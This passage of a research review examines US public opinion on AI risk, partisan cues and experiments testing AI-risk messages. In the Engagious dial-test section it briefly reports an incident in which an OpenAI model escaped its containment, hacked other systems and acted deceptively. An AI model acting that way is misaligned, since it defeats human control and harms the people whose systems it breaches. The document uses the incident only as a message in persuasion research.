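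These questions mostly state a goal but omit who would enforce it, what it would cost, and which politicians want it. A Republican who wants "independent safety standards" might still reject a bill that creates a new federal agency, as the survey of legislators suggests. The polls show that advocates have a large potential audience in both parties, but they don't measure how many people would still support them during a fight over a particular law.

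Neither party has established itself as the one to trust on AI, and the answer varies with the wording:

| Sponsor (September 2026) | Which party people prefer on AI |
|---|---|
| The New York Times and Siena | Small Republican lead |
| Rasmussen Reports | Clear Democratic lead |
| AP-NORC | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | Democrats 42%, Republicans 29% |

The first result is from Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), the second from Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, and the last from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). AP-NORC recorded distrust of both parties as a separate answer, whereas Quinnipiac asked voters which party would do better and counted "no difference" only when they volunteered it. Most of the Democratic lead in the Quinnipiac poll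 may therefore come from people who trust neither party much. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

### How opinion has moved since 2021

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in the years after 2021, but the difference had disappeared by 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The 22-point gap over the pace of AI in 2026 comes from another pollster, which asked a different question, so it doesn't show that Democrats have since become much more worried than Republicans. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without being worried about it in daily life.

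The evidence of change in trust is firmer because Pew repeated its questions. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. The gap between the parties had shifted by 29 points, leaving Democrats less confident than Republicans.

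The simplest explanation is the change of president in January 2025. People tend to trust a government run by their own side, so the reversal probably reflects views of Trump and Joe Biden more than views of AI. This also makes the question a poor measure of support for regulation, since a Democrat may want strict rules but doubt that the current administration would enforce them.

Views of companies have changed too. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats were doubtful, but two years later the share was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, shows a similar change. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

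Anthropic had a partisan gap of only one point. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have kept Anthropic from looking like an ally of Trump, which would suggest that people judge AI companies partly by their relations with him. This is only a guess, since it rests on one company and one year of data.

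### What voters did in November 2026

Polls from the November elections seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. In CBS News exit polls, data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, were a major factor for more than half of voters. But Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 percent. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the same respondents put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

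Both can be true, because a voter may count data centers among several major factors and still name the cost of living as the main one.

In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed building a data center in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, which CBS News took as a benefit to the party. Those voters may have already planned to vote for Democrats, so the poll cannot show that the issue won votes.

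Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democratic and Republican areas that voted for restrictions differed little. These results show that hostility to the industry can cross party lines when the issue is local. They are weaker evidence about views on AI existential risk, because many of the voters' complaints were about electricity bills and water.

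### Political messages without a party

Many politicians had avoided AI as a defining issue before 2026. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why with an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either no statement or one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

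The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Of those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign.

| Change, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
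| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to sign. They also tended to weaken existing beliefs. For example, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from AI as an issue, because they look for issues that rally their supporters and divide them from opponents.

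The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad, because the pessimistic message, the one most like a warning about AI, did not significantly reduce willingness to sign. The losses came from the other two messages, and the loss of 3.0 points could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5.5. The researchers found no remaining effect on policy preferences among the 2,991 people who answered a follow-up survey about two months later.

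The politician had no party, so the experiment tested political arguments without party cues. A voter who hears a warning from a real senator also learns which side it comes from. The statements were only about jobs, and the researchers collected their data before Trump's second term. The experiment helps explain why AI had not polarized voters by 2024, but it cannot show what happens once party leaders take sides.

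DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer to testing party cues by telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it about a quarter less persuasive. To test cues on AI policy, a researcher could show everyone the same bill on safety tests and randomly name a Democratic or a Republican sponsor. If support is around 70 percent, about 2,600 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between Democrats' and Republicans' support that is 10 points wider under one sponsor than under the other. Asking about the risk as well as the bill would show whether a cue changes belief in the risk or only support for the bill.

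### The September 2026 campaign against AI safety

Some prominent Republicans and their allies began sending strong cues in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that received more than 170 million views. Weeks of news coverage of AI risk followed, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing development.

The main account of the response is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* by Johnston (2026), a critic of the AI industry. Johnston says figures on the technology right called safety advocates "doomers" and "woke" and linked them to effective altruism. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

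Some critics of AI risk warnings say that wealthy donors fund the warnings to promote left-wing or "globalist" aims, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that this funding shows the concern is manufactured. Some of them also say that existing liability law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, can take the place of new regulation.

Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But a donor's motives do not show whether the danger is real. Persily, quoted by Mills, thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe on that scale.

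Johnston mainly replies that the accusation also fits the accusers. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and sort those from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. All nine increased sharply after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future, whose backers include investors and an OpenAI co-founder.

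This is reasonable evidence that people with an interest in avoiding regulation spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because people who dislike AI safety would react to the same viral news at the same time even without coordinating. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry, and a few were on the left.

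Johnston thinks the campaign is working in many ways and points to support from politicians and the White House. There is less sign of an effect on Republican voters. In an AP-NORC poll taken more than two weeks after the resignation, Republicans were still about as likely as Democrats to give high priority to human control of AI. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, however, nobody can rule out that the Republican share had fallen.

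Many Republicans may not have received a clear cue. *Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure. Cues often need time and repetition to take effect, so these early results do not show that Republicans will ignore the campaign.

### Whether partisan allies harm the cause

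Safety advocates disagree about whether to accept help from partisan politicians and groups. Some fear that if Democrats champion the cause, Republicans will turn against it. The four triggers give some support to this fear, since advocates whom one party distrusts can provoke that party into organised opposition.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a short LessWrong post from 30 November 2026, makes the opposite case (garrison, 2026). Garrison argues that when an issue is popular and prominent enough, embracing it makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. Garrison accepts that more hostility from the right would be bad, but doubts that partisan allies would cause it.

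Its evidence is a set of political examples. Trump retreated on tariffs after intense partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Republican criticism did not make Biden want a looser border policy. When Bernie Sanders attacked Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

The author also wants advocates to fund and support right-wing groups that work on AI risk. Such groups can use moral reframing, which means arguing from values their audience already holds. According to the post, they will rarely refuse money from a donor who also funds the other side, unless the donor is as well known a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

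Polls support the claim that AI regulation is popular. It is less clear that the issue is prominent, since AI came last in Cygnal's poll on what decided people's votes. Politicians' behaviour partly fits the argument. Mills reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers as the elections approached, which suggests that a popular cause can attract both parties. But a campaign adviser who pointed out this shift had not seen either governor's internal polling.

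The examples are weak evidence because garrison chose cases that fit. A fair test would also count popular proposals that lost support after one party adopted them. Tariffs also differ from superintelligence because voters can see what a tariff does to prices. They have to take most claims about future AI on trust, so party cues should matter more there.

The argument also concerns voters more than legislators. A Republican senator can vote against a popular bill because party leaders or donors oppose it, and few voters will notice if AI is not their main concern. Colorado's insurance bill passed without Republican votes because Democrats controlled the legislature. In Congress, advocates would need the president's signature or enough votes from both parties to override a veto, so losing one party's support would hurt their chances more.

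But one partisan fight does not necessarily fix the parties' positions. A year after the insurance vote, some of the same Colorado Republicans supported limits on facial recognition. Sanders and Steve Bannon could both defend state AI laws without becoming less partisan, because each gave his own followers a reason to agree.

The risk from partisan allies therefore depends on what advocates ask for. Independent safety standards have enough support that a Democratic champion probably won't drive most Republicans away. The risk is greater for a permanent ban, because a ban raises the question of government power and gives leaders more room to define the proposal before voters understand it. Advocates who accept a prominent ally from one party could recruit one from the other at about the same time, before either party comes to see AI risk as the other side's cause.

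## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Most of the evidence on insults, labels and party cues comes from topics other than AI, but several teams have shown people messages about the dangers of AI and measured the response. A single message usually makes people somewhat more worried. It has a smaller effect on their support for regulation, and hardly anyone has checked how long either effect lasts.

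### Fear, hope and news framing

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment, done for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group. The other three each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe because people misuse it or because it escapes control. The first article covered only the danger, the second emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

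Participants then rated the risk from 1 to 7. The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent gave the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

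All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It is therefore reasonable to guess that hope is best for winning support for regulation, but this has not been established.

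People who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, whichever article they read. So if the hopeful article had an advantage, it probably wasn't because readers felt hopeful. But its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause.

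The experiment used only one article per emotion, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. Its author also cautioned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

A larger survey experiment, published in the journal Science Communication in 2025, tested news framing on 3,165 Americans in May 2024. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The others also read an invented news article of about 400 words that described either the benefits or the harms of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education.

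| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Effect of the article on benefits | Effect of the article on harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good impact on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

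The article on harms changed people's expectations twice as much as the article on benefits. It also slightly reduced their confidence that science can solve problems (by 0.22 points), which is a drawback for advocates who rely on the authority of scientists.

The harms in the article included surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write. The results therefore show that a warning about AI can change opinions, but not that a warning about extinction can. In an earlier experiment, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of them, 55 percent supported the development of AI, compared with 58 percent of people who read no such message.

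The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This may be why 1,330 people remained in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other two. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them from only those two groups could account for some of the measured effect.

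### Arguments and counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

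In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. The organisers removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent.

Counterarguments are the most likely reason for the change of direction, but the organisers did not randomly assign people to read them, and the first poll was very small. The rise in the main poll is also uncertain. If about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

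The control, one of the eleven arguments, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising participants' estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, but lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Ratings of how convincing a message seems are therefore a poor measure of whether it changes people's minds.

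The argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent, did worst. A commenter suggested that people lowered their answers towards this figure. That is plausible, since half the participants had started at 11 percent or higher and would have found the experts' figure reassuring. But only about 45 people read each argument, too few to rank the arguments with confidence.

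The same commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response. Nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment on AI risk, although it would resemble a real debate more closely than either version of the poll.

How researchers ask about change also affects the results. In a pilot experiment, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal AI rules. In the main AI Impacts poll, where people gave an estimate before and after reading, only 20 percent raised theirs. The two studies used different material, but asking people whether a message has changed them also encourages them to say yes, so Wilson's figures probably overstate the effect.

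### Tests without a control group

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* made one controlled comparison and one uncontrolled one. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read articles that described chatbots or recommendation systems in either human or mechanical terms. On 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two styles.

Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare their answers before and after reading. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not.

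People who read a doomsday message came to see AI's impact on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the outcome most closely related to AI existential risk.

The result on societal impact is the most reliable because the researchers asked the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after, and gave them to everyone in the same order. If people tend to answer the later questions more pessimistically, confidence in testing would have appeared to fall even if reading the articles had no effect. Comparing the Doomsday readers with those who read neutral articles would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers analyzed only the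 change within the Doomsday group.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

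About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine respondents raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
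|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The survey followed the same people, so the rise cannot come from different people answering the second time. It is also unlikely to come only from sceptics dropping out, because the forty people who completed the first survey but not the second would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise among the others.

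But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just spent an hour listening to an author may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and answering the same question twice can prompt them to reconsider. A controlled version would randomly send half the audience to an unrelated talk and give everyone both surveys.

The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the event, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. A less interested or more hostile audience might have reacted quite differently. The event shows that concern can rise even when a live discussion includes objections, but the average increase of six points is weak evidence about the general public.

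The pattern among newcomers is more informative, because people at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have judged that they had known little before. The "expert" result also depends on just two people who lowered their estimates.

AI professionals may respond less to messages about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts' concern about catastrophe rose slightly after they read material on AI safety, but the change was not statistically significant. It also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because experts who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, rather than because the reading persuades them.

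### Abstract and concrete dangers

Extinction from AI is hard to picture, while most people know someone who could lose a job. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to test which of AI's dangers would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which have a practical interest in how to mobilise the public.

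The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which had modest scores. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk ranked last overall. The paper's abstract ranks it last in every demographic group, but the results section ranks it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

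This method ranks messages but does not show whether any of them works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must score below zero even if all 18 messages would lead people to act. The winning messages might also persuade nobody. The survey had no control group and did not measure people's opinions of AI before and after reading the messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues give two explanations for the low score for existential risk. One is that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They make a similar point about the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions on nuclear war at a time when people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Their other explanation is that people tend to avoid reminders of death. This fits the ranking less well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they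 did better than messages about inequality.

Even a concrete topic may not lead people to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem with politics. Similarly, in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's pessimistic statement about AI and jobs did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition.

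Concrete details can make a message about a given AI risk more effective. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after stories about an identifiable victim than after those that gave statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference.

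That result conflicts slightly with the ranking of the 18 messages, where plain statements of risk did better than emotional storytelling. One of the least successful messages was about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. A single line may be too short to make readers care about a person. The two tests also measured different things, with one measuring concern and the other the most compelling reason to act.

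Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of expert warnings with a real event. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious held two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

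In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a sizable persuasive effect, and people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible.

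This result is promising but is weak evidence that incidents work better than warnings. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. News about AI also changed during those weeks, including news of the incident itself. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

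There are still good reasons to expect an incident to persuade people. Someone who thinks AI companies use fear as advertising can dismiss a chief executive's warning, but will find it harder to dismiss a real break-in. The weak result for expert opinion in the AI Impacts polls also supports this expectation. But an incident is only indirect evidence about extinction, because a model that hacks a few systems is far from one that nobody could stop.

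Researchers could isolate the effect of the incident by giving everyone the same script except for one paragraph. One group would read the executives' warnings in that paragraph, another would read about the incident, and a third would read neither.

### Concern and support for policy

The Georgia State results show that concern about AI can have only a weak effect on views on policy. The article on harms lowered expectations of AI by 0.80 points but raised the rated importance of regulation by only 0.21, about a quarter as much. Many participants may already have thought regulation important, leaving less room for the score to rise. The two questions also measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

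The Doomsday readers became less confident in safety testing, one of the main policies that safety advocates propose. If that change was real, a frightening message followed by a call for compulsory tests might leave some people thinking that the tests would be useless. The Oxford experiment suggests that explaining how a policy would reduce the danger, as well as how serious the danger is, could prevent this.

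In its first round, Engagious found that participants supported six policies whether or not they were concerned about catastrophic risks. The policies included mandatory reports of incidents, a way to shut AI down in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. Liberals worried that companies would ignore such rules or that government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

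Support for moderate rules also seems to persist after people hear some opposing arguments. In a survey of 1,202 American adults in summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Even so, majorities in both parties favoured five proposals before Congress for regulating AI. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the argument reduced support.

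Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. They may have been reacting as much to how the script was written as to the case for faster AI, so a fairer test would use a script written by accelerationists.

A warning about extinction may matter more for policies that require larger sacrifices. Fear was correlated with support for a pause in the Oxford experiment, and someone who worries only about present harms has less reason to want all advanced AI development to stop. Advocates may be able to raise both subjects, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction reduce concern about present harms. The Engagious scripts combined them, starting with jobs and children before moving on to catastrophe, but nobody tested whether another order would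 work better.

Participants could give these answers without taking any action. Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would follow through by giving them a link to a real petition at the end of the survey. Almost 43 percent had said they intended to sign one, but about 3 percent did. The petition to both promote AI and protect workers received 52 percent of the signatures, compared with 36 percent for the pessimistic petition and 12 percent for the optimistic one. The researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell which message led to more action.

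### How long the effects last

Almost all these tests measured opinions within minutes of the message. The exception is Battiston and colleagues' two-month follow-up, which found no remaining effect on whether people wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80).

The effect may have lasted even though the follow-up did not detect it. The pessimistic statement had originally raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The follow-up had about a quarter of the original sample, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. Even if the whole effect had lasted, the follow-up would have had about a one in four chance of missing it, and a higher chance if the effect had shrunk. A US presidential election and the collapse of Germany's government had also given people other things to think about.

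In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the effect of the statement about jobs had faded at the same rate, about 2.4 to 2.8 points would have been left, and the follow-up would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect that small.

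That benchmark may be too generous. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people about 40 to 50 percent more than a written message did, so the effect of a short text about AI could fade faster. A frightening incident might be easier to remember than a political argument, but the Engagious tests included no follow-up. No one yet knows whether reading about AI existential risk changes opinions for longer than a day.

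### Tone and group identity

None of these tests compared a rude warning about AI with a polite one, and only one randomly varied the speaker's group. Several varied fear or human-like language, which could be mistaken for tone, but an article can be frightening without being rude.

| Test | What the researchers varied | Connection with tone or identity |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford experiment | Fear, hope or both | Emotion, without insults |
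| Georgia State experiment | Benefits or harms | None |
| AI Impacts | The argument | None |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | Human or mechanical language | Wording, without insults |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The danger and the style of appeal | Some messages mentioned what other people think |
| Engagious | Leaders' warnings or an incident | Compared liberal and conservative listeners |

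*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) came closest to testing identity. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Voters rated statements about AI by five public figures without knowing who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders need moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man" and serves a rich elite. Only 32 percent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed.

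Removing the speakers' names let voters react to the words, but it also removed the party cues. Hawley's statement still used identity framing by setting workers against an elite. Its popularity doesn't show whether that framing helped, because the statements made different claims. Showing the names to half the voters would have revealed how much each name raised or lowered support. The framing could have been tested with a version of Hawley's statement that left out workers and the elite.

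In a second part of the survey, Toscano and Stone did assign identity at random, by having each voter read about a Democratic or a Republican candidate. The candidate had one position on AI, such as making companies liable for harm to children, and voters said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who would regulate AI companies, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic ones.

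These results suggest that a candidate from either party can please their party's supporters by backing such a law. But Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting how a single position would change their vote. They also did not ask whether the candidate's party changed how dangerous voters thought AI was. Harm to children is also a much less disputed problem than extinction.

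## Messengers and conversations that change minds across groups

A warning about AI that fails with an audience might succeed if it appealed to different values, came from a different speaker or was part of a real conversation. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on other topics. They have been more successful at making opponents think better of each other than at changing people's beliefs about an issue.

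### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing from the audience's own values. It builds on research suggesting that liberals judge issues mainly by fairness and care, while conservatives often rely on loyalty, authority and purity. A conservative may therefore find an argument about fairness irrelevant, even if they don't object to its conclusion.

The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did much to develop the technique. They found that conservatives supported universal health insurance more when they read that it would mean fewer infected and diseased people, an appeal to purity, than when they read that everyone deserves to be healthy.

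Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce conservatives' aversion to AI through moral reframing. Their surveys had found that conservative Americans were less comfortable with uses such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis, apparently because they saw more risk in them. The researchers then wrote two versions of an argument for using AI in health care. The conservative version was based on reducing the number of diseased people, and the other on making access to treatment fairer. In a second experiment, which included only conservatives, the conservative version also appealed to tradition and patriotic duty.

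| Readers | Support after the conservative argument | Support after the liberal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, first experiment | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| Liberals, first experiment | 7.07 | 7.90 |
| Conservatives, second experiment | 6.23 | 6.26 |

Neither result for conservatives differs significantly from zero. The first experiment had about 54 conservatives, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. The second had 188, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.3 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible but a medium one is unlikely. Among liberals, support was clearly lower after the purity argument, by almost half a standard deviation.

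One explanation, from *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025), is that conservatives may value loyalty and purity about as much as fairness and care, so both kinds of argument appeal to them, while liberals distinguish more sharply between the two. This fits Castelo and Ward's results. Another possibility is that conservatives were worried about the risk, and the researchers had deliberately not tried to reassure them.

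These experiments provide little evidence about whether moral reframing would help AI safety advocates. Castelo and Ward wanted conservatives to accept AI, but safety advocates want them to worry about it, which may be easier if they are already suspicious. Castelo and Ward's account of conservative opinion is also out of date, since Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast.

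### Speakers who share the audience's identity

People may hear a message that conflicts with their politics as an attack on who they are, but it should seem less threatening from someone they regard as one of their own. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) tested this in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, using an argument for a federal tax on meat to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, a policy they expected conservatives to dislike.

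In the first study, 651 Americans said how likely they were to try to persuade friends and family to support the tax. Two weeks later, they all read the same argument, presented as coming from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation. Overall, their intention to persuade others rose no more when the organisation shared their politics than when it didn't.

The second study measured attitudes to the tax instead and made the speakers more distinctive. Its 855 participants read the argument from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company, each in language that suited the speaker. The professor was more persuasive among Democrats than among Republicans, though the effect was small. The radio host had no such advantage among Republicans.

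Carpenter and Cruz also measured "oneness", partly by asking people how readily they would use the word "we" for themselves and the speaker. People who felt more oneness changed their attitudes more (r = 0.36), but the researchers measured this after the message, so some people may have felt close to the speaker because they liked the argument. Republicans did not feel much oneness even with the radio host, perhaps because a conservative who calls for a meat tax no longer sounds like one of them.

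A Republican who warns about AI and calls for a policy that Republicans associate with Democrats, such as a new federal agency, could have the same problem. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that a conservative speaker might do better by proposing a more moderate policy.

### What a mismatched message costs

A message that matches its audience may outperform one that doesn't because the match helps or because the mismatch hurts. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues separated these effects by adding a neutral message. In 2020, they showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three advertisements for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version offered services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one set up neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one worked with community leaders. The text also described the charity's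 goals in political terms.

The researchers' statistical model gives these differences in attitude to the charity, compared with the neutral advertisement:

| Reader's position on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative) | Liberal advertisement | Conservative advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.07 standard deviations | −1.05 |
| 4 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.60 | +0.07 |

For a moderate liberal, the negative effect of a mismatched advertisement was about 15 times as large as the positive effect of a matched one. Matched advertisements were clearly more effective than the neutral one only among people near the ends of the political scale. Mismatched advertisements also made people more willing to act against the charity, for example by discouraging others from volunteering.

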